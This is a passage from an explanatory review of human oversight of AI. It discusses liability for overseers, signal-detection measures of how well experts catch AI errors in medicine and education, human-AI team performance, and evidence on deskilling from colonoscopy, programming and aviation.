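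In that case, he argues, requiring oversight can be worse than useless. A government agency can adopt a faulty algorithm and answer critics by pointing to the official who makes the final decision. The requirement gives the public a false sense of security and lets the agency and the vendor blame that official for errors.

Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular decision, such as a judge considering a risk score for one defendant. His criticism therefore applies to real-time oversight, not to a safety team that studies thousands of cases and can withdraw the algorithm.

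The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called a person who takes the blame for a machine's failure a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the overseer absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it.

Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, applies the idea to a fatal 2018 collision in Arizona, in which a self-driving Uber car failed to classify a pedestrian correctly. Uber settled with the victim's family. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been streaming a television programme, with negligent homicide. Htin attributes her distraction to the way attention fades when people passively watch a reliable machine. Uber should have expected that, but the driver could have watched the road, so the case supports sharing the blame more than it supports excusing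 her.

Social workers who use software to predict which children are at risk can be in a worse position. If they override a prediction and a child comes to harm, people may blame them for ignoring the data. If they follow it and the software turns out to discriminate, people may blame them for that too.

Htin, a lawyer, also argues that when a law requires a task no human can reliably perform, it effectively requires a breach of duty. Suppose a hospital buys a tool because it finds tumours that doctors can't see, and the law requires a doctor to verify its findings. On Htin's argument, the hospital is at fault as soon as it uses the tool.

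Whether fault is automatic depends on the kind of law. American courts often assess negligence with the Learned Hand formula, which makes it negligent to omit a precaution that costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. If a $20 check would prevent a one-in-10,000 chance of a $1 million loss, the expected loss is $100, so omitting the check is negligent. But if no amount of effort would let the doctor verify the tool's findings, the cost of verifying them is in effect infinite. As Htin acknowledges, some would conclude that failing to verify them is not negligent. He worries that courts will instead reason backwards from the accident and assume somebody must have been careless.

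This defence may be weaker against a statutory duty. The EU AI Act requires the deployer, here the hospital, to assign competent overseers, so if none exists, the hospital is in breach, not the doctor. That seems right, because the hospital can decide not to use the tool.

### What pessimists would do instead

Green would make government agencies prove that oversight works before they rely on it. An agency would have to explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, and give evidence that people can oversee it as planned and that it improves their decisions. The agency would then publish this justification, and could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved the justification. The public will usually know less about the algorithm than the officials do, but it would judge whether the agency has good evidence and whether the use is acceptable at all, which is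 easier than what an overseer has to judge.

Good evidence may be hard to get for rare failures, and a private customer may be unable to see it. Bauer analyses a financial substitute, in which a firm that sells human backup for AI promises to pay if the backup fails. A large enough promised payment would credibly signal competence, because a firm with poor overseers could not afford to offer it. But in Bauer's model, courts in the United States and Austria would enforce the payment only up to the actual loss, which is too little to distinguish good firms from bad ones.

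Narrowing an AI's autonomy is less drastic than withdrawing the AI. Drawing on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh recommend deliberate points of friction where users can inspect or stop an agent before a small error spreads. Htin suggests requiring judges to write down their reasons before seeing an algorithm's risk score. Friction takes time, and much of an agent's value lies in working without constant approval, so a company has to decide which actions justify the delay. It is probably justified before an agent deletes a patient database but usually not before it renames a file.

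Institutional oversight spreads the work across organisations. Passi and Singh want builders to make agents easier to inspect and steer, and deployers to give overseers time, training and authority, as well as access to records after an incident. Htin proposes that if an AI causes harm nobody can explain, courts should presume the developer negligent unless it can show that it followed a recognised process for managing risk. Deployers would also be legally required to report serious failures to a central database.

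Institutions are also limited in how well they can oversee AI. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) applies Ashby's law to audits of AI agents, describing this as "an application, not an information-theoretic proof". Agents keep producing new behaviour after an audit ends. To enforce a legal requirement continuously, an institution needs a way to measure whether the system meets it, a rule for when to act and a means of intervening. For instance, an employer that wants its hiring software to treat men and women equally would need regular figures for both, a threshold for concern and somebody with the power to suspend the software. The employer would need to understand the requirement and the figures more than the software's reasoning.

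The remaining option is not to use the system. Green recommends this for any algorithm that violates fundamental rights, is poorly suited to the decision or is untrustworthy, even if a human would oversee it. He doesn't want governments to give up algorithms altogether, and refusing a useful one means losing its benefits. Aidoc's head-scan tool found most of the bleeds that Stockholm's first readers had missed. If a hospital rejected the tool because its radiologists could not oversee it perfectly, it would have to find those bleeds another way or wait for the second reading.

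## Do knowledgeable overseers catch AI errors?

Green concluded in 2021 that people cannot reliably provide the oversight that governments ask of them. Nuclear regulators, bank supervisors, and Lin and colleagues all assume that people can if they know enough. Researchers have tested this assumption in experiments where people of varying expertise work with an AI that is sometimes wrong. To interpret the results, we need to score overseers on unnecessary interventions as well as missed errors.

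### Hits, misses and false alarms

Suppose an AI produces 1,000 outputs, 10 of them wrong, and its overseer flags 80% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, has a name for each result:

| | 10 wrong outputs | 990 right outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer flags | 8 hits | 99 false alarms |
| Overseer accepts | 2 misses | 891 correct acceptances |

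Only 8 of her 107 flags, or about one in 13, point to a real error, mostly because errors are rare. If the AI improved to one error in 1,000 outputs, she would raise about 100 false alarms for each actual error, and her colleagues might start to ignore her.

Her sensitivity, written d′, measures how well she tells wrong outputs from right ones:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(10%) is −1.28. Her d′ is therefore 0.84 − (−1.28) = 2.12. Someone who flagged outputs at random would have a d′ of zero.

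Her threshold is how suspicious she has to be before she intervenes. If she becomes more reluctant and flags only 1% of the right outputs, her d′ can stay at 2.12, but her hit rate falls to 42%, so she misses about six errors instead of two. She also raises 10 false alarms instead of 99. Her original threshold is better only if a missed error does more than about 23 times as much harm as a false alarm. A missed bleed in the skull could easily be that much worse than a second look at a clear scan.

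In general, she should flag an output if the signs she sees are more likely to come from a wrong output than from a right one by at least this factor:

(right outputs / wrong outputs) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

If an AI produces 990 right outputs and 10 wrong ones, right outputs outnumber wrong ones 99 to 1. If missing an error is also 99 times as bad as raising a false alarm, the two ratios cancel, and the overseer should flag any output that looks more like an error than a right answer.

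Knowing the task, or where the AI tends to fail, should raise an overseer's sensitivity (d′), and knowing how often the AI is wrong should help her set the threshold. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which studies AI models as overseers, points out that low sensitivity calls for a more capable overseer, while a wrong threshold calls for recalibration. For example, a radiologist who reads scans well but distrusts every mark the tool makes needs recalibration rather than more training in anatomy.

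A test of overseers should therefore measure both how many AI errors they catch and how often they flag correct output. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) warns that a test that counts only the errors caught rewards overseers for being suspicious. The forced-error exercise that AESIA recommends could have this fault, because a radiologist could find every unmarked bleed by flagging every scan. The hospital would also have to count the clear scans she flagged.

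### What expertise adds

Faas and colleagues note that organisations typically choose either task experts or people trained to detect AI failures as overseers. Most of the experiments concern task experts, and most of those took place in medicine.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggested ratings they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at all levels of experience rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists rated 20% correctly, the moderately experienced 25% and the very experienced 46%.

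Experience therefore made almost no difference unless the AI's suggestions were wrong. A hospital that checked these radiologists' results only when the AI was working well could not have told which of them would catch its mistakes. Even the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions. We can't infer from these percentages how often radiologists make such errors in hospitals, because the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of tools in clinical use and no patient depended on the answers.

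Another experiment measured how often AI corrected clinicians as well as how often it misled them. Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals looked for a torn knee ligament in 200 MRI cases, once with an AI's diagnoses and once without, at least two weeks apart:

| Clinicians | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with AI | Mistakes the AI corrected, per person | Right answers the AI spoiled, per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
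| 9 sports medicine experts | 96.5% | 98.2% | 4.4 | 1.6 |
| 16 sports medicine trainees | 89.8% | 96.2% | 15.7 | 3.1 |
| 15 other orthopaedic clinicians | 79.0% | 95.5% | 36.1 | 4.5 |

The clinicians with the least specialist knowledge gained most from the AI, but it also misled them most. When the AI was right and a clinician had been wrong alone, the clinician switched to the right answer about 97% of the time. When the AI was wrong and the clinician had been right alone, the clinician switched to a wrong answer about a quarter of the time. Some of these changes would have happened anyway, because people don't always give the same answer twice.

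Other medical studies also find that novices are more vulnerable to AI errors. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation of breast-imaging decisions, a higher level of training was associated with about 90% lower odds of automation bias. The size of that effect is uncertain because the study had only 20 trainee radiologists and used written descriptions instead of images.

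Professional status can also make people more willing to overrule an AI without making them better at it. *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 47 trained tutors with 48 people recruited online. Everyone had a short lesson on how to praise students, then judged whether examples of praise were effective. GPT-4 labelled each example, and the researchers arranged for four of every 20 labels to be wrong.

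When participants saw only the label, the tutors overrode 34% of the wrong labels and about 21% of the right ones. The online participants overrode about 25% and 13%. Both groups had a d′ of about 0.4, meaning they were about equally able to tell wrong labels from right ones. The tutors caught more errors because they were more willing to disagree, which also led them to override more right labels. Their accuracy averaged 70%, compared with 74% for the online participants and 80% for accepting every label.

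Without AI, the tutors had also done no better than the online participants, so the experiment shows that a job title is a poor measure of domain knowledge, not that domain knowledge is useless. The problem may be wider, because Medical Economics reports that highly trained experts, including doctors, are the most inclined to distrust and override algorithms.

Experts can tell AI errors from correct output better than chance and still miss many of them. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts rated how far they agreed with an AI's assessments of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. Between a planted error and a correct assessment, an expert agreed less with the error 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Under the usual assumptions, this corresponds to a sensitivity (d′) of about 1. An overseer with that sensitivity who wrongly flagged 10% of correct outputs would catch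 about four errors in ten.

Senior specialists can also miss AI errors on hard tasks. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* describes how surgeons rated AI answers to 15 complex heart-surgery cases, then saw reference answers and could change their ratings. They changed 7.6% of their ratings from favourable to unfavourable and only 2.6% the other way. Their expertise let them recognise the faults once they could compare the AI answers with the reference answers.

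### Noticing that the system has changed

The overseers in these experiments judged one output at a time, but overseers may also have to notice when a system that used to work well no longer does. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested this in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (2026). They had 30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students classify 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI. The researchers told them the AI was 96% accurate. It was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the second ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the picture on the screen didn't match the sound.

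The participants' accuracy fell from 81% to 58%. Afterwards, only six of the 48 said without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 said so when asked about changes. Experience did not affect the results.

Half the participants had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, as a hospital might require of a radiologist who relies too much on a tool. Their unaided accuracy stayed steady, so they still had the knowledge they needed. But they often gave up a right answer after seeing the AI's wrong one. On the last ten recordings, 52% of their final answers were correct, compared with 65% for the group that saw the AI's answer first. Giving an answer first may still help in other ways, such as maintaining a doctor's skill, but it did not improve oversight here.

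### What training about AI adds

Participants' knowledge of the system did not help them in the heart-sound experiment because it was out of date. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the 96% figure may have led people to doubt themselves instead of the AI, since their confidence in their own answers fell faster than their trust in the AI. This explanation is tentative because every participant saw the figure, so there was no group without it for comparison.

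Overseers can also receive more general training in how AI models work and how to question them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. Half received its normal suggestions, and the other half received suggestions with deliberate errors in three cases.

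Doctors offered the chatbot's normal suggestions scored 85% on average for their diagnostic reasoning, while those offered flawed suggestions scored 73%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the errors lowered scores only on the cases that contained them, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. Using the chatbot was optional, and about 70% of participants used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

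Sánchez points out that the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether AI-literacy training works. Untrained doctors might have done even worse. The trial does show that 20 hours of training is not enough to protect doctors from bad advice, so the awareness of automation bias that the EU AI Act calls for may not be enough either.

A second trial suggests that information about the particular case is more useful. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 doctors with AI training worked through six cases with suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1, and the suggestions for three cases again contained errors. Half the doctors also saw the chatbot's overall accuracy on a benchmark and, beside each suggestion, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others, although the true effect could plausibly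 be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The ratings came from three other AI models, so these doctors had a second opinion as well as more knowledge of the system. The trial also can't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the benchmark figure.

Even case-by-case information does not always prevent mistakes. Before the knee experiment, the clinicians learned how accurate the AI was at each level of confidence and saw examples of its errors. The researchers warned them not to depend on it when its confidence was low, and the screen showed its confidence for every case. The AI still misled them most often when its confidence was low. All the clinicians interviewed afterwards denied that it had misled them, though it caused nearly half of the mistakes they made with its help.

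People may be generally poor at judging whether AI has helped them. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 65 of 185 medical students became more accurate after using AI and 26 became less accurate. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the other students did, but they did not seem able to tell good influence from bad. An overseer's claim that she checks AI output carefully is therefore weak evidence that she does.

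The researchers in the knee experiment used their existing results to estimate what would happen if the software withheld its least helpful diagnoses. Hiding 16 of the 200 would have prevented about 42% of the cases in which the AI turned a right answer into a wrong one, while losing about 3% of its corrections. They didn't test this in a new experiment, but the estimate shows how a designer could use knowledge of the system on the overseer's behalf.

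Someone can be comfortable with technology and still not know when a system is wrong. For *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to mark a piece of student work that already had a score of 5 out of 10. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the score, and others that an AI had. Each teacher also saw which of the student's five answers were right, so the fair mark was easy to work out.

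When the fair mark was 8 and the suggested mark was 5, teachers' marks were off by about 1.4 points on average if the suggestion was labelled as a colleague's, and by about 0.3 points more if it was labelled as an AI's. When the fair mark was 2, the label made no significant difference. Teachers who were younger, highly educated and confident with technology deferred to the AI most, so an employer who picked its most enthusiastic AI users as overseers could be picking the wrong people.

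Overseers who see one case at a time may be unable to work out a system's error rate themselves, as with the Stockholm head-scan tools. Sánchez describes a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone evaluated it independently. A study of 38,455 hospital stays then found that the tool missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and about 88% of its alerts were false.

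### Do people and AI do better together?

In a 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) explains that the result depended on which was stronger. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat people alone by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

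A likely reason is that people who are better than the AI at the task can tell which of its answers to reject, while people who are worse often reject good ones. If so, how much an overseer needs to know depends on the system. A radiologist who improves the results of this year's tool might, with the same knowledge, worsen the results of a more accurate tool next year.

The 2024 findings came mostly from older AI that sorts things into categories, so newer systems might have solved the problem. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that humans and AI working together did worse on decisions than the better of the two alone but gained on creating content, and that the experiments from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect either way.

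Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. On average, people working with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35. The 0.35 figure is much less certain because only 171 of the 1,955 results had tested the AI alone. Combinations did better when people and AI divided the work, for example by taking different subtasks, but this could reflect other differences between the experiments.

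Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave half of 50 doctors access to GPT-4 while they worked on difficult written cases. Access made no measurable difference to the doctors' scores. The median was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

In one exception, *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working with GPT-4o outperformed GPT-4o alone, although people alone answered only 55.5% of the questions correctly. They improved even on questions GPT-4o could not solve by itself. The researchers think that drawing out information, checking for errors and relying on the AI to the right degree are parts of one skill. If so, it could be worth testing overseers for that skill as well as for domain knowledge.

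These comparisons don't show whether an overseer is worth having. Average accuracy usually counts every mistake equally, but an overseer who wrongly rejects ten good outputs and stops one fatal error may have done her job well. A hospital also can't know that the AI will perform as well as it did in the experiment.

### Why the Swedish mammography trial went well

The largest success for expert review with AI is a Swedish breast screening trial of about 106,000 women, which compared the usual reading by two radiologists with reading supported by AI. The screening programme used the AI's risk score to decide whether one or two radiologists read each scan. Sánchez reports that radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, with 44% less reading to do.

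When researchers also counted the cancers that appeared between screenings, the AI-supported programme had caught 80.5% of all cancers and the standard programme 73.8%. The false-alarm rate was 1.5% in both. A lower threshold for flagging cancer would have raised the false-alarm rate along with the detection rate, so the AI-supported programme was better at telling cancer from healthy tissue. Its d′, a measure of that ability, was about 3.0, compared with 2.8 for the standard programme. The trial did not measure whether fewer women died.

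This task was easier to supervise than the written cases in Goh and colleagues' trial because the radiologists were trained for exactly this job and the AI pointed to a place on the image that they could check for themselves. A chatbot gives a finished diagnosis, and checking it can take as much reasoning as reaching one alone. Sánchez suggests that this explains the difference between the two trials, but notes that neither tested the idea. The idea fits evidence in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify.

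The trial compared radiologists with AI to radiologists without it, so it doesn't show how often radiologists caught the AI's errors. In a small experiment that Sánchez reviews, ten British screening readers looked at the same 60 examinations with and without AI. Of the cancers that the AI missed, they typically found 71% alone but only 39% with AI. In the Swedish trial, the extra cancers that radiologists found with the AI's help presumably outnumbered any that they overlooked because of it.

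### When more knowledge would not help

Together, the experiments support requiring overseers to have domain knowledge, as long as that means being able to judge the case at hand without the AI. They also support giving overseers current information about where a particular system fails, preferably when they are making a decision. The case for general AI-literacy courses is weaker, because the trials with doctors who had such training did not compare them with doctors without it. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that a warning reduced the bias people picked up from a faulty AI, but the participants were not experts and the medical task was simulated.

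Most of these experiments gave people a clear task, few distractions and no reason to approve bad work. Overseers in ordinary jobs may have the knowledge but be unable to use it. In the example with 1,000 outputs, investigating all 107 flags would take nearly 18 hours if each took ten minutes. An overseer with four hours could investigate 24 of them and would confirm about two errors instead of eight, even though her d′ would be the same.

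An organisation can make better use of an overseer's time by sending her the outputs most likely to be wrong. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 audits of patient records. Two of the systems were almost equally accurate, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To reach 76% accuracy with human review, the first needed people to check 39% of its cases and the second only 30%. How much review a system needs therefore depends on how well its errors can be located as well as how many it makes.

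Incentives can change how much evidence an overseer needs before intervening. Sánchez notes that doctors may be liable either for following wrong AI advice or for rejecting correct advice. If a hospital punishes doctors more for rejecting correct advice than for following wrong advice, they have a reason to intervene less often, however well they read the evidence. The 2025 trial's registration on MedPath lists time pressure, fatigue and financial incentives as factors that can worsen automation bias, but the trial did not vary them. We know much less about how strongly these pressures affect overseers than about the effect of expertise.

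An overseer without authority may detect every error but be unable to prevent any of them, as happened to the FAA specialists whose managers overruled them. An employer can distinguish these problems from ignorance by asking an overseer to recheck a sample of outputs she has already reviewed, with no deadline. If she finds errors that she missed the first time, she probably needs more time or different incentives. If she had originally flagged the errors and nobody acted, the employer should look at who can ignore her.

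## Does understanding last once AI does the work?

Those experiments tested people at one point in time, and most of the experts had probably learned their jobs before AI could help. As an overseer, a radiologist who used to search every scan herself may mostly confirm what a tool has found, and a programmer may approve code instead of writing it. If their knowledge depends on doing the work, they could meet a competence standard when appointed but fall below it a few years later, and their successors might never meet it.

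### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described this problem in industrial plants. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch the machinery and take over when it fails. But taking over is a skill, and people lose skills they don't use. An experienced operator can move a plant to a new output level with a few smooth adjustments, but after years of watching automatic controls, the same operator may overshoot and have to correct, as a beginner does. The operator then can't tell whether odd readings come from the fault or from clumsy corrections. Taking over also requires more skill than usual, because something is probably wrong with the plant.

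Knowledge fades as well. Bainbridge pointed out that people recall best what they use often and learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her time relied on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would not have the same skills. The most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may therefore need the greatest investment in operator training.

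The argument applies most directly to overseers who must take over. Even a radiologist who only has to reject wrong marks, and doesn't need a plant operator's timing, must know how to judge the scan, and that knowledge could fade too. The evidence on whether AI causes this loss differs between people still learning a skill and people who already have it.

### Failing to learn

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for writing programs that do several things at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. A randomly chosen half could ask an AI assistant that was able to write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

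The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The AI group did not finish significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The gap was largest on debugging, the skill that someone who approves AI-written code needs most. Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them.

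Scores also varied with how people used the AI:

| What the programmer asked the AI to do | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Answer questions at first, then write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly fix or check the programmer's code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Explain concepts only | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Write code and explain it | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
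| Write code, then answer questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own way of working, so the more capable programmers may have asked better questions. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure what anyone remembered a month later.

In Bergh's experiment, the students who had used ChatGPT remembered less of their work than the others because they had learned less to begin with. A second test two days later showed that they did not forget any faster. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) similarly finds significant learning gains among programming students only when they could still use AI in the test.

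Some trials are more encouraging. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, describes a trial in which about 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics. Students with an ordinary GPT-4 tutor did 48% better in practice than students without AI, but 17% worse in a later exam taken without AI. A version of the tutor that gave hints instead of solutions improved practice even more and caused no detectable loss in the exam. In another trial, with 211 people, access to an AI assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain was among people who had asked it to explain concepts.

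Fan thinks the outcome probably depends on how much of the thinking the learner does, but this hasn't been established yet. In the meantime, an employer shouldn't assume that a year of working with AI teaches a new overseer as much as a year of doing the work.

### Losing a skill

The best-known evidence that experienced people can lose a skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres introduced AI in late 2021 and switched it on or off depending on the date.

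In the three months before the doctors started using AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI. The true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The fall remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The study had no comparison group of centres without AI, so AI may not have caused the fall. Science Media Centre Spain (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the centres introduced AI. Busier doctors may have searched less thoroughly. The number of advanced adenomas they found per colonoscopy hardly changed. Sánchez looked for other direct evidence that AI had made clinicians less skilled and found none.

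Three months is also a short time to lose a skill that these doctors had built over an average of nearly 28 years. They may have recognised adenomas as well as before but searched less carefully, because they had got used to a tool doing the searching.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies and recorded how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

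| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. The inexperienced doctors' apparent improvement almost disappeared when the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each colonoscopy. A modest loss is still possible, since the results are compatible with the experienced doctors' rate falling to about 23%. These doctors also gained nothing from the AI, so they may never have relied on it.

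The Polish and Norwegian results can both be right. When researchers measured the doctors' unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may wear off after doctors stop using AI. That would be good news for a hospital planning for a power cut, but it matters less for oversight, because an overseer has to catch the AI's errors while using it.

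### More code and fewer comments

A programmer can also lose track of a particular program, without losing any general skill, by not reading it. In most software projects, a colleague reads and comments on each proposed change before it becomes part of the program. This is one of the main ways programmers come to understand code they didn't write.

Bodkin and colleagues measured how such reviews had changed in 2,135 open-source projects from 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared early 2024, before AI coding agents were common, with October 2025 to June 2026. By the second quarter of 2026, the median regular contributor was submitting 183% more code, or nearly three times as much. Reviews changed as follows:

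| Source of the change | Reviewed by another person, early 2024 | Reviewed by another person, June 2026 | Comments per 1,000 lines, early 2024 | Comments per 1,000 lines, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accounts, no AI use detected | 77% | 79% | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| Ordinary accounts, AI use detected | No such changes found | 71% | No such changes found | 1.4 |
| High-volume accounts | 49% | 20% | 1.8 | 0.8 |

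The 42 high-volume accounts each had at least 300 changes accepted in a single quarter. Bodkin and colleagues selected them by volume, so some may use simple automation instead of AI. Their review rate also fell partly because new projects joined the sample. In projects that were active throughout, people still reviewed 44% of these accounts' changes in June 2026. For ordinary accounts, the gap between changes with and without AI disappears if projects are weighted by number of contributors instead of number of changes.

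Comments per line fell by more than half, mainly because the changes became much longer. The monthly figures imply that comments per reviewed change from ordinary accounts fell by only about a fifth.

Comments are only a proxy for understanding. A reviewer may fully understand a well-written change and have nothing to add. AI may write long stretches of routine code that need little discussion, and the line counts include automatically generated files. A reviewer can also suggest a better name for a variable without knowing what the program does. Bodkin and colleagues accept that neither steady nor falling figures prove how well reviewers understand the code, so they would check whether the figures predict the results of comprehension audits.

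The review rate for high-volume accounts is more worrying than the number of comments. If four out of five changes get no second reader, at most one person understands most of that code, and an AI may have written it for them.

### Practice, drills and retesting

Airlines have dealt with this problem for decades, because autopilots do most of the flying. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France jet over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The crew stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. French investigators found that the co-pilots had never trained to fly by hand at high altitude. In 2013 the FAA encouraged airlines to have their pilots fly manually more often.

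Practice at the controls may not be enough. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still mostly handle the aircraft, even if they rarely flew by hand. They had more trouble with the thinking that automation usually did for them, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or noticing that an instrument had failed. An AI overseer's work is mostly this kind of thinking.

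Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time in each shift or, where that was impractical, practise on a simulator. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article, also calls for people who work with AI to practise regularly without it. But the Polish doctors had plenty of unaided practice in the months after AI arrived, when they did 648 colonoscopies without it and 734 with it, and their unaided detection rate still fell. If AI caused the fall, practice may need to include feedback on what the person missed.

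Rotating people between supervising AI and doing the work could fail for the same reason. The case for rotation is stronger for beginners, who would at least do the work before they had to supervise an AI doing it.

Employers could also choose tools that leave more of the thinking to people. In a logic-puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people asked for help more often when they had to give up less to get it, and that those who asked did worse once help was no longer available. The paper suggests that a tool could wait for the person's own attempt or give only part of a hint. Answering first did not improve oversight in Schlicker and colleagues' experiment, but that experiment was too short to show whether the habit preserves skill.

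Drills with planted errors let overseers practise noticing rare faults. Airports add images of weapons to X-rays of real bags, then tell the security screener about them. Bainbridge warned against making a control system fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. A hospital could avoid this loss of trust by using old scans, as in the forced-error exercise, and revealing the planted errors straight afterwards. It should also remind radiologists how rare real errors are, or they may become too suspicious of the tool in ordinary work. The drills can measure whether someone still catches errors, but it is less clear that they stop the ability from fading.

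Periodic requalification tests, which nuclear operators already take, would identify people whose skills had slipped and give the rest a reason to practise. Someone would have to supervise the tests to stop people from using AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, 25% did so despite an explicit warning.

### Would it matter if the skill went?

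Some skills are not worth keeping once software can do the work. An accountant who uses software rarely needs to add up long columns of figures by hand, and can spend the time looking for suspicious payments. Lin and colleagues similarly distinguish deskilling, which is losing the ability to do a task by hand, from losing the understanding that oversight requires. In their view, only the second undermines oversight.

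Colonoscopy shows why this could be right. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by about 8 percentage points. If the AI is always on, patients might be better off with a doctor who uses it and whose unaided rate has fallen by 6 points than with one who never uses AI. The doctor may also become better at judging the AI's marks, a new skill that a test without AI would not measure.

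But manual skill and understanding may be hard to separate. The programmers who used AI fell furthest behind in debugging, and the airline pilots had the most trouble noticing failures and keeping track of the flight. An overseer needs these abilities even if she never does the task by hand. Bainbridge would say that people build this understanding by doing the work.

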